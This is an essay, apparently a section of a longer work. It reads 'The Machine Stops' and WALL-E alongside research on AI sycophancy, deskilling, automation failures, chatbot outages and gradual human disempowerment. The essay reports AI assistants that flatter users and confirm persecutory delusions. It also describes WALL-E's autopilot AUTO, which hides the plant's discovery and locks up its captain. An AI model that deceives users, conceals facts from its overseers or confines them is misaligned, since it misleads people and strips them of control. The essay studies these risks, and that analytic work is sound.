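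The study defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a single conversation what someone truly values, so they mostly rated the potential for these harms. In one common pattern, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's words unchanged. In another, the AI confirmed someone's belief that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them.

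Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

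The researchers studied users' opinions in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. When there were signs of actual harm, the ratings depended on the type of harm. People who had sent a message in the AI's words and regretted it rated the conversation well below average, while those who seemed to have taken on a false belief rated it above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

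These ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered, since the raters saw only one answer to each question. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to testing preference. In one of its studies, 500 people each talked to a flattering AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The flattering AI got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

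Companies use ratings like these to train their models, so users' short-term tastes can shape the help that everyone gets later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that such ratings will often reward an AI for saving people effort or making them feel capable, while revealing little about whether their abilities are growing or shrinking. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this concern. They took the kind of model companies use to score answers in training and had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 questions designed to invite disempowering replies. It chose disempowering answers about as often as random selection would have, so it didn't reduce the problem, but it didn't amplify it as much as the raw ratings might suggest.

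Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill as a harm. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only when they needed it to perceive the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on that judgment.

Vashti's weak legs are a good test of this rule. In a city with trains and lifts, they would matter very little. Under the Machine, she could find out whether people live on the surface only by going there, as Kuno does, and she has neither the strength nor the wish. So in losing a physical skill, she has also lost the means of correcting a false belief.

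### Once nobody has to learn

The loop explains how adults lose skills, while Stuart Russell's argument about enfeeblement concerns people who never acquire them. In *Human Compatible* he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings. That is plausible, since something like 100 billion people have ever lived and ten years each would be enough. Every generation has had to repeat this learning, because knowledge that nobody learns is soon useless.

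Russell thinks people have made the effort to learn mostly because they had to, since otherwise "things just completely fall apart". Schools give grades, academies give prizes, and people sincerely admire learning, but he believes these customs exist mainly because societies needed competent members. If machines take over the work, that need disappears, and he expects the customs could then decay very quickly unless people take steps to preserve them.

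Nearly everyone in a rich country learns to read because the law requires them to go to school and life is hard for those who can't read. If only enthusiasts learned to read, reading might end up about as common as chess. People still study chess even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997, so a skill can outlive its usefulness, but chess has always been a pastime for those who like it.

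Forster's story suggests a milder version of Russell's fear. The Machine's people still learn. They attend lectures all day and admire ideas above everything else, but the ideas no longer need to be right, because no one will build or decide anything based on a lecture about the French Revolution. A society could therefore keep its schools and prizes and still lose much of what they were for.

In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell imagines well-designed machines that agree with us that people should stay vigorous. They might hold back so that we have to exert ourselves. But exertion is tiring, so we may build machines that give slightly less weight to our vigour and are "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be". He calls this a very slippery slope. The thumbs-up ratings may lead us down it without anyone deciding to go.

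### If the passengers are content

Everything so far assumes that weakness is bad for the people who become weak. That would puzzle the passengers of the Axiom, who are fed, cheerful, and healthy enough to live. Anyone who calls their condition a disaster has to explain what is wrong with it, preferably to the passengers themselves.

The case for letting people choose such help is stronger than readers of the two stories usually admit. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason to force anything on them. By this argument, if the passengers in *WALL-E* like their chairs, a critic may try to persuade them to get up but may not force them to.

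Most of what the robots do is also work that people have always wanted to escape. Toil is harder to praise after a ten-hour shift of cleaning other people's floors than from a comfortable study. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would not need slaves. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century people might need to work only 15 hours a week.

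Dependence is the normal condition of civilised people. Adam Smith pointed out in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that even a day-labourer's rough woollen coat is the work of a great many strangers. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead went further in 1911, writing that civilisation advances as people become able to perform a greater number of important operations without thinking about them. Few of Forster's readers could grow their own food or set a broken leg. If that doesn't shame them, it is hard to see why the passengers in WALL-E should be ashamed of depending on robots.

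These arguments refute the view that dependence is bad in itself. Sharma and colleagues concede that deference isn't inherently a problem and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. So the critic needs to show how dependence on the Axiom is different.

One difference may be where the passengers' wishes come from. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster built a theory on this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), arguing that satisfaction is poor evidence of a good life when people have unconsciously adjusted their wishes to what they can get. Russell warns that an AI whose job is to satisfy people's preferences could gradually change those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He notes that culture and propaganda have long shaped people's preferences to suit those in power.

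This reply would discount everyone's wishes, since upbringing shapes them all, including the critic's own taste for effort and fresh air. A fairer test is whether people keep a preference after they have learned how they came by it and have tried the alternative. John and Mary seem delighted when their screens go off and they discover the ship around them. Vashti is a harder case because she sees the Himalayas and closes the blind. She might do so because of her training, or because she dislikes mountains.

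A second reply is that the passengers, though content, may not be able to leave. David Hume used nearly the same example in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) to argue against the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared this to claiming that a man consents to a captain's rule by remaining on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off. The Axiom's passengers were born on board. Their ancestors chose a cruise of about five years, and no later generation chose to be on the ship.

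For most of the voyage in WALL-E, no one is at fault for the passengers remaining aboard, because there is no living planet to go to. After EVE finds the plant there is one, and AUTO hides the fact. Mill's principle of liberty can't justify keeping the passengers aboard at that point. He held that people can't use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. The justification is even weaker here because the passengers' ancestors made the choice for them.

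Outside fiction, people rarely lose the ability to escape a dependence all at once. An essay in UnHerd on Forster's story and home delivery says of modern people that "we won't turn back because we can't turn back", and a few paragraphs later that "we do still have the choice". The assessor's figures show how these apparently contradictory claims can both seem true. She is as free to practise in the fifth year as in the first, but the burden of doing so is seven times as great.

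The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a third reply. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time and the slave has no way to stop him. Pettit calls this condition domination. It doesn't depend on what people want or whether they can leave, and it describes the passengers well because AUTO could have locked up their captain at any time during the centuries when it left them in peace.

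Pettit's idea also explains why Smith's labourer is in a better position. The labourer depends on shepherds and weavers, but they have little power to treat him as they like, because he can buy from others and a court may hear him if someone cheats him. Making the passengers stronger would do little to limit AUTO's power over them. They would need a reliable way to know what AUTO was doing and to overrule it.

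Pettit's idea of domination fits Forster's story less neatly. It requires somebody who could choose to interfere, and the Machine may have no will. The Central Committee clearly can choose to interfere, as when it threatens Kuno with Homelessness. But if the Committee vanished and the Machine kept running, its people would be just as helpless, and it is not obvious that anyone would be dominating them.

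The last reply is that doing things for oneself is part of a good life. Mill believed this as firmly as he believed in leaving people alone. He imagined automatons that could build houses, grow corn, try legal cases and even say prayers, and thought that replacing men and women with them would be a considerable loss. He wrote that our mental and moral powers, like our muscles, "are improved only by being used".

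Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether we would plug into a machine that could give us any experience we liked while we floated in a tank. He expected most of us to refuse, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them. He thought we also want to be a certain sort of person, and he called someone in the tank "an indeterminate blob".

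Nozick's word suits the Axiom, but his argument only partly fits, because the passengers' drinks and conversations are real. The intuition against plugging in is also less reliable than it seems. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students in 2010 to imagine that an experience machine was already producing their present lives, about half said they would rather stay in it. Much of our reluctance to plug in may be reluctance to give up the life we know, which Vashti shares.

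A more practical version of this reply concerns other people. In *Welcome to WALL-E's World*, a commentary on the film, Littlejohn observes that the passengers have nothing left to do for one another, because robots clean the halls, raise the babies and repair the other robots. He sees no shame in relying on others, and borrows the phrase "the dignity of dependence" from the writer Leah Sargeant. But he thinks people also need to be needed, and that they develop competence largely to have something to offer. This explains why depending on a friend can be good for both people, while depending on a service leaves the person being served with nothing to give. It may also explain why the passengers come to life when they have to pass the plant from hand to hand.

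These replies justify different actions. The value of doing things oneself is a good reason to invite people out of their chairs but a poor reason to force them, since contented people may weigh it differently and are entitled to. Doubts about where their wishes came from justify giving them information and a chance to try something else. The lack of an exit and AUTO's power over the passengers are stronger complaints, because neither requires telling the passengers they are wrong about their own happiness.

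Suppose the passengers in WALL-E knew about Earth, could go there whenever they liked and could overrule the autopilot, and some still preferred the ship. McCrea could tell them that he wants to live and not just survive, but that would only be his view. The film never introduces a passenger who would rather stay on board, though after seven hundred years there would surely have been a few.

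## What happens when nobody can repair the system

A passenger who chose to stay on the Axiom would be trusting it to keep working. The ship's services seem to have run smoothly for seven hundred years, so *WALL-E* never shows what happens when they fail. In the third part of "The Machine Stops", the Machine's services fail, and the people who depend on them cannot repair them.

### The Machine breaks down

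The builders of the Machine are long dead. They left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. Forster says people serve the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". If a fault begins in one worker's portion and shows up in another's, neither can trace it.

Kuno is the first to notice that the Machine is stopping. He now lives not far from his mother, and he calls to tell her after years of silence. He says he knows the signs, but she laughs before he can explain them. She and a friend agree that the phrase "the Machine is stopping" means nothing to them, then discuss the gasping sighs that have begun to spoil the symphonies of the Brisbane school.

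Vashti has already complained about the sighs. The Committee of the Mending Apparatus promises to deal with them shortly, which annoys her because the Machine has always put things right at once. She asks whether anyone else has complained, and the Committee refuses to answer because the question is "unmechanical". The number of complaints would show whether the sighs are one listener's nuisance or a sign that the Machine is failing. It would also settle the matter for another friend, who hears a jarring noise and can't tell whether it comes from the wall or from inside the friend's own head.

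After a while people stop complaining about the Machine's faults. Vashti comes to hear the sigh in the music as part of the melody, and people get used to mouldy fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine. They learned long ago to accept beds of the wrong size. This habit of acceptance did no great harm while the Machine was sound, but now it keeps them from noticing the decay.

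Nobody can get used to not sleeping, however, so people do notice when the beds fail to appear. Forster dates the collapse of humanity from that day. People suspect sabotage and call for war, until the Committee of the Mending Apparatus confesses that the Apparatus itself needs repair. This calms them. The lecturer on the French Revolution says the Apparatus has treated them so well in the past that they will wait patiently for its recovery. But while it is broken, no other fault can be repaired, so the faults accumulate.

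As the Machine fails, the light dims and the air turns foul. Euthanasia stops working and pain comes back. People talk hysterically of a "provisional dictatorship", and somebody asks the people of Sumatra to study the central power station, which is some 10,000 kilometres away in France. Forster mentions no other attempt by ordinary people to learn how the Machine works. Most people pray to their Books instead.

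Then the communication system fails all over the world. The lecturer had used it to keep his audience calm, and people in separate rooms had no other way to organise a repair. The Machine's hum also stops, and the silence kills many thousands who have never lived without the sound.

### Vashti's door

Vashti presses the button for her door, which she seldom uses. The door opens because it works on "a simple hinge of its own" and has no connection with the power station, but she thinks for a moment that someone has mended the Machine. An engineer would call the door a good fallback, since it is simple and still works when everything around it has failed.

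In the tunnel outside Vashti's room, people are screaming, fighting to summon trains that will not come, and pushing one another onto the live rail. Some are yelling for respirators, which hardly anyone defended when the Central Committee abolished them. Other people have always repelled Vashti, so she closes the door and sits down to wait for the end.

Vashti's disgust only partly explains why she stays inside. She can open the door without the Machine, but beyond it she would need things that depend on the Machine, including the trains and a respirator. Everyone else also needs the tunnel at the same time, whereas Kuno had trained for his climb and had the ventilation shaft to himself. Vashti would probably have died even if she had gone out. The door would have been far more useful to her years earlier, when she had no wish to go anywhere.

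When Vashti accidentally opens her door again, she finds Kuno, who tells her that the Homeless are alive on the surface. Humanity's fallback is therefore the people whom the authorities threw out to die. Vashti fears that some fool will start the Machine again tomorrow. Kuno answers that humanity has learned its lesson, but nothing in the story supports his confidence, and nearly everyone who learned that lesson is dead.

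### The captain's manual

In *WALL-E*, Captain McCrea switches AUTO off with the manual override. He is lucky that it still works, since the film gives no sign that anyone has tried it in seven hundred years.

The captain in WALL-E asks the ship's computer to define Earth, then asks about the sea, farms and dancing. When he finds a printed manual, he speaks to it and waits for a reply. He is as ignorant as anyone in Forster's story, but the ship still holds much of what people used to know, and he can get answers from its computer. Vashti can look up which button to press in her Book, but nothing in the story suggests that she could learn from it how the power station works.

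Returning to Earth tests the humans in WALL-E more than switching off the autopilot does. McCrea tells the children on board that they will grow vegetable plants and "pizza plants", which makes it easy to sympathise with the doubters at the test screening. The end credits, which Jim Capobianco created to answer them, show people and robots rebuilding together in styles that follow the history of art.

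WALL-E's credits are a hopeful ending rather than an argument, but they sensibly show the robots still running. The passengers can take several years to learn to farm while machines do what they can't yet do. Vashti's neighbours would have had to learn everything within hours and in the dark.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Real factories and power stations usually have operators who are supposed to take over when the automatic system fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about industrial plants such as chemical works, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why these operators may be unable to do so.

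Her argument begins with designers, who regard people as unreliable and so automate every task they can. People are left to watch the machine and to handle whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases.

Suppose an operator used to adjust the flow through a reactor fifty times a day. After automation, she does it twice a year, when something has gone wrong. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to adjust again. Such skills fade without use, so after some years of watching, she may perform like a novice, even though an emergency requires more skill than an ordinary day. She also lacks a recent feel for the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but in an emergency she doesn't have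 that time.

Watching the system is also hard, because even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

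Written instructions can't cover every fault, so designers count on operators to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence". The Machine's workers are in the same position, since they have full directions but nobody can go beyond them. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned by running them by hand, which the next generation would never acquire.

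Bainbridge points out that a good automatic system can hide its own failure by compensating for it. For example, a heating system in a leaky building may burn more fuel every week to keep the rooms at 20 degrees. Nobody inside feels any change until the boiler reaches its limit, and then the building goes cold quickly. For this reason she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". In Forster's story the people themselves compensate by lowering their standards a little at a time, as they do when they get used to the sighs in Vashti's music.

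Her main remedy was to have operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so training should cover general ways of solving problems as well as particular responses. Some failures develop too fast for any person to respond. She thought nobody should build the plant if designers can't provide a reliable automatic response to these failures and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her last irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

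Operators may want practice at manual control more than their employers want them to have it. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual.

### Sixteen airline pilots

Research on pilots provides some data on Bainbridge's argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a flight simulator and removed some of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

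The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. When they flew an arrival with the autopilot off and no automatic guidance on how to move the controls, they left the assigned course only once in 48 chances. They held their speed less well than when flying on autopilot, but the difference could be due to chance.

The pilots did worse when they had to keep track of the route themselves. On a modern flight, a computer tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg by itself. Casner and colleagues had the pilots navigate by radio beacons instead, which all 16 had learned in training but none had practised recently. Fifteen found the beacon without trouble, so they remembered how to work the equipment. But only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Three went below the minimum safe altitude on the chart. Seven later misjudged the point at which a pilot who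 can't see the runway must abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. They lost track of where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does for them.

In another test, the researchers made the pilot's altimeter lag. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, yet 12 followed the altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Five of those 12 hadn't checked the other altimeters in the cockpit, which were working. Like Vashti's friends, the pilots could notice a fault without working out what it was.

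The study doesn't show how much skill the pilots had lost. They hadn't taken the same test years earlier, and there was no comparison group of pilots who had always navigated by hand. A real copilot would also have volunteered help, but the one in the study had instructions not to. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, so inattention on the day may explain some of the errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following the flight closely whenever the computer was on, which would link the inattention to the loss of skill.

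The encouraging finding about pilots' manual flying skills is also less secure than it looks. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and, according to its subtitle, automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, writes that a lack of manual practice contributed to several accidents and incidents, but accepts that automation has made flying safer overall. Airlines therefore don't need to remove autopilots, but can fund manual practice alongside them.

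### When ChatGPT went away

Much less is known about how people cope when they lose a chatbot. The best natural experiment began on 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted four weeks. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study 88,022 people in Italy, France and Portugal who share code on the website GitHub. They measured output by counting new projects, saved changes and proposed changes, and compared the Italians with similar programmers in the other two countries.

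Italian output was 6.4% lower during the ban, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 10%. It returned to its earlier level after the ban ended. The weekly figures are less clear.

| Week of the ban | Italian output relative to the week before the ban |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% lower |
| 2 | 2.9% lower |
| 3 | 0.7% lower |
| 4 | 7.4% lower |

Only the first week's fall is clearly more than chance. The figures for the next two weeks suggest that people were adapting, and the fourth week is puzzling. It contained a public holiday on a Tuesday, which Portugal shares but France doesn't. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days, but that wouldn't account for people who also took the Monday off.

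Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, looked at the first four working days of the same ban and found even less disruption. Experienced programmers' overall output didn't change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones actually became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes. (An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a 50% fall in the likelihood of releasing software in those two days, but the researchers have since replaced it.)

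Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised beginners' output the most, which conflicts with the other study. The two studies used different measures and different comparison countries, which may explain some of the disagreement. Output did not collapse in either study.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because ChatGPT was only four months old. Nearly all these programmers had learned to work without it and could go back to their old methods. Some could also get round the ban, and GitHub's own coding assistant remained legal. The ban shows what happens when people lose a new tool, but the Machine's people have never lived without the Machine.

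Some of today's users are a little closer to that position. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten heavy users in South Korea to do without AI chatbots for four working days. They accepted poorer writing, dropped some tasks and put others off until the study was over. One student said she wouldn't have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. A junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug".

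They also reported understanding their work better and feeling that it belonged to them, and two found other people more helpful than the chatbot. Ten volunteers are too few to show how common any of this is. They also knew that the chatbots would be back in four days, so it made sense to put things off. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, in which 45 of 119 software workers said that working without such tools was slower or harder, but generally not impossible. These are people's own estimates, and the 747 pilots might have given similar ones before they entered the simulator.

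Nobody seems to have published comparable output figures for a more recent interruption, although there have been many. Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of faults, received 314,996 reports about Anthropic's Claude in the first three months of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Anyone who visits such a site can find out whether others have complained, which Vashti's Committee refused to tell her. The figures show how many people reported trouble but not how much work they lost. ChatGPT's typical daily number of reports almost halved in the year to April 2026, although its use grew. That is good for its users, but it also gives them less practice at coping without it, as Bainbridge's last irony suggests.

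### Who understands the code

In an October 2026 filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The French technology site LeMagIT reported this under the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), or "Claude now writes 90% of Claude's code". The share may well rise further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself.

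People learn a system partly by building it, and Anthropic's engineers now do less of the building and instead direct and review Claude's work. Reviewing can be enough, since a good reviewer can understand code she didn't write, but there is now far more code to understand. Infobae reported from the same filing that each engineer's daily code contributions in the third quarter were over 45 times the 2024 level.

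Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 (an invented figure). She would now contribute 4,500. Even if she could review 500 lines an hour, reading them all would take nine hours a day and leave no time for directing anything. So either people read only part of the code closely, or AI does much of the reviewing.

That need not be a disaster. No single person understood every line of a large program before AI either, and Forster's complaint that nobody understood the whole also applies to most banks and hospitals. It matters more that somebody can find out how a part works when it breaks. An AI has a great advantage over the Machine here, because an engineer can ask it what a piece of code does, have it trace a fault, and test its repair before anyone relies on it. Software teams also usually keep a record of every change, so they can often go back to a version that worked. With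 this kind of help, the people of Sumatra could much more reasonably have been asked to learn about a power station in France.

The reply is weaker when the fault lies in the AI. If it made a mistake about how a piece of code works while writing it, it may repeat the mistake when explaining it, and an engineer who can't check the explanation learns only the AI's account of the code. Bainbridge described a version of this problem in which people use a computer because their own judgment isn't good enough for a task. They can't check each of its decisions, only whether the results look acceptable. A second AI from another company can help because it is less likely to make the same mistake, though models trained on similar material may share some mistakes.

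The 90% figure doesn't measure whether Anthropic's engineers could keep its systems running without Claude. A company could test this by having its engineers run a system without AI for a day, choosing one whose failure would do little harm.

### What a fallback needs

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing decisions to machines permanently disempowers people only when they have lost every realistic way of restoring their influence. The ways they mention are the right to decide, a replacement for the machine, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Vashti's door illustrates why such ways must be realistic.

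A fallback has to be independent of the system it replaces. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. One of Oh and colleagues' participants liked to switch from one chatbot to another when she wanted a different answer, but switching might not have helped during this outage if the second chatbot also used Cloudflare's network.

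Somebody also has to test the backup. Hospitals run their emergency generators regularly because a generator that has stood idle for years may not start. People who are supposed to take over from a machine also need regular practice, and Bainbridge's short spell of manual control in each shift would provide it. It would also show how good they still are while there is time to correct any decline. Without this practice, the insurance assessor who has stopped writing her own reports might not find out that her skill has declined until the machine is down.

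Finally, there have to be enough experts for everyone who needs them. A firm that lets its own experts go can plan to hire outside ones in an emergency, and this may work well if it is the only firm in trouble. But if hundreds of firms use the same AI and it fails, they will all call the same few experts, much as everyone in Vashti's city tries to use the tunnel at once.

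## Whether a whole society can lose control gradually

Practice and backups protect people when a machine fails. They are little help if the machine keeps working well but people no longer affect what it does. The bank clerk who is an excellent judge of borrowers but can't overrule the software is in this position. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a whole civilisation could end up there too, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

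### Why societies look after people

The argument begins with why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People have some direct control because they vote and choose what to buy. These systems also can't run without people, which gives people a less visible protection. An employer who needs staff has to offer them enough to turn up. A government that needs taxes, soldiers and officials damages itself if it treats its people too badly.

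David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He thinks citizens have only weak control over their governments even in democracies. In his view, Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries mainly because free people with property made those states rich.

Culture had a similar check, because a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval sect that he describes as opposed to both violence and sex. (A crusade and the Inquisition also had a good deal to do with their disappearance.)

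Countries that live on oil revenue offer a rough test. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that these states have little incentive to look after their citizens because they don't depend on their citizens' work, and it expects the same of states that live on taxes from AI. It claims that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the two Gulf states. Most Saudi citizens live fairly comfortably, and many have government jobs, but they don't elect their government. Their situation illustrates the argument better than poverty would, because it shows that a state can keep people comfortable without giving them much say in how it is run.

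Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But most Norwegians also kept working and paying taxes, so their government continued to need them. The oil states therefore support the idea as a tendency, and suggest that it matters whether a country has democratic institutions before the oil money arrives.

### What happens when machines can do it instead

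The argument's next step is that AI could replace people's participation in all three systems. Economists often reply that there is always more useful work to do, so people will always be employable at some wage. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but points out that employing somebody has costs besides the wage. Nobody wants to hire a 12-year-old, even for a dollar an hour, and the law forbids it. He expects employers to see adults the same way once machines are more reliable, and thinks people will come to consider it reckless to put a human surgeon in charge of an operation.

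In culture, machines could produce most of what people read and watch, and eventually pass ideas among themselves. In government, they could replace officials and soldiers. A general who wants to seize power today has to persuade many soldiers to go along, but Duvenaud says a general with an army of robots might only need the administrator's access.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push people to replace themselves with AI when they might otherwise decline. 80,000 Hours' guide *Gradual disempowerment* describes how this could unfold through steps that each make sense to the people taking them. A financial firm does well with AI traders, and its rivals copy it. Later, a company's board tries to go against its AI's advice, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Government officials no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough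 to change them.

Competition can have this effect even if nobody copies anybody. Suppose firms that keep people in charge of decisions start with 90% of a market and grow by 5% a year. Firms that leave decisions to AI start with 10% and grow by 15%. (The numbers are invented.)

| Years | Market share of firms with people in charge | Size of those firms compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 |
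| 10 | 78% | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 59% | 2.7 times |
| 30 | 37% | 4.3 times |
| 50 | 9% | 11.5 times |

No firm in this market has changed its policy. The owners of the traditional firms have no obvious reason to complain, because their businesses are more than eleven times as large as when they started. But the AI-run firms now determine almost everything that happens in the market. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have less and less influence. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer reliably meet their basic needs.

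A tax that cut the AI-run firms' growth to 5% would keep the shares where they are. But it would have to apply to every firm, and a government might hesitate to impose it if other countries had no such tax. So whether people can correct the economy depends on how much control they have over the state.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others. Companies that no longer employ many voters can still lobby the voters' representatives. AI-made media can change what voters want, and a government that doesn't depend on voters' taxes has less reason to provide what they want. Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, expect an earlier stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, important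 work could drift away from those values while people still do part of it.

These links could also work in people's favour. Voters who control their government can tax AI companies and use the money to fund independent newspapers. People start with considerable influence in all three areas, and the links alone don't explain why they would lose it. In this argument, the main cause is competition. If governments could control competition, the rest of the argument would be much weaker.

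Finally, the loss may become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it for good. The distinction is useful because many occupied countries have later regained control of their own affairs. People might also keep their formal authority after losing any real means of using it.

One reason the loss might be permanent is that people recover from setbacks partly by working. Duvenaud points out that someone who loses all her savings can get a job and start again, but not if nobody will pay for her work. The same is true of political power. Populations have often won rights by refusing to work, fight or pay taxes, but these refusals achieve nothing if the state doesn't need what people are withholding.

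### Where the stories fit

Forster's story fits most of this argument better than *WALL-E* does, but neither contains the competition that drives it.

| Step in the argument | "The Machine Stops" | *WALL-E* |
|---|---|---|
| Society serves people partly because it needs them | Good fit: Kuno says the Machine would let people die if it could work without them | Poor fit: the ship looks after passengers who contribute nothing |
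| Machines replace what people contribute | Partial fit: people still tend the Machine | Good fit: robots do nearly all the work |
| Competition rewards whoever replaces people | No fit: one Machine covers the earth | No fit on the ship, which has no rivals |
| Influence lost in one area weakens people's hold on others | Good fit: without respirators, people can't check what lecturers tell them | Fits the backstory, in which one company came to own every government |
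| The loss becomes permanent | Good fit: people regain control of nothing before the Machine stops | Poor fit: McCrea takes control of the ship and goes home |

Kuno's remark about the Machine nearly summarizes the argument of Kulveit and colleagues in one sentence. The story also fits their view that a society can lose control without a villain, since the Central Committee announces changes that it doesn't direct.

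Forster's characters are looking for comfort, but a manager in a competitive economy might hate handing decisions to AI and do it anyway because her firm would otherwise close. Warning her about the dangers of an easy life wouldn't help.

A society can also lose control without its people losing any skills. Duvenaud compares people's future to that of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The aristocrats were no worse at running estates than before, but estates had become a smaller part of the economy.

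Gradual loss of control could also end in hardship. Duvenaud expects a comfortable period first, perhaps a long one, in which goods and services become very cheap and people live in something like luxury apartments. The danger comes when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. A family living on one acre might then look "criminally decadent" to everyone else, because the same resources could run millions of artificial minds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a similar path that ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive.

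On this account, the Axiom could depict the comfortable period. Its robots have looked after useless passengers for seven hundred years, which seems to contradict the idea that people are safe only while they are needed, but the Axiom has no competitors. Suppose a second ship had put its passengers off and used the space for more engines and factories. If the two ships then needed the same fuel, caring for passengers would put the Axiom at a disadvantage.

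AUTO fits the argument worst of all, because it enforces one man's secret order by locking up the captain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three ways the philosopher Adam Bales thinks AI could disempower people: by actively exercising power over them (domination), by undermining their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). AUTO is a clear case of domination, but Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with the other two, which don't require a machine to give anyone orders. AUTO is also a single machine, so McCrea can solve the problem by switching it off, which nobody could do to a market with thousands of firms.

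### Slow damage and sudden collapse

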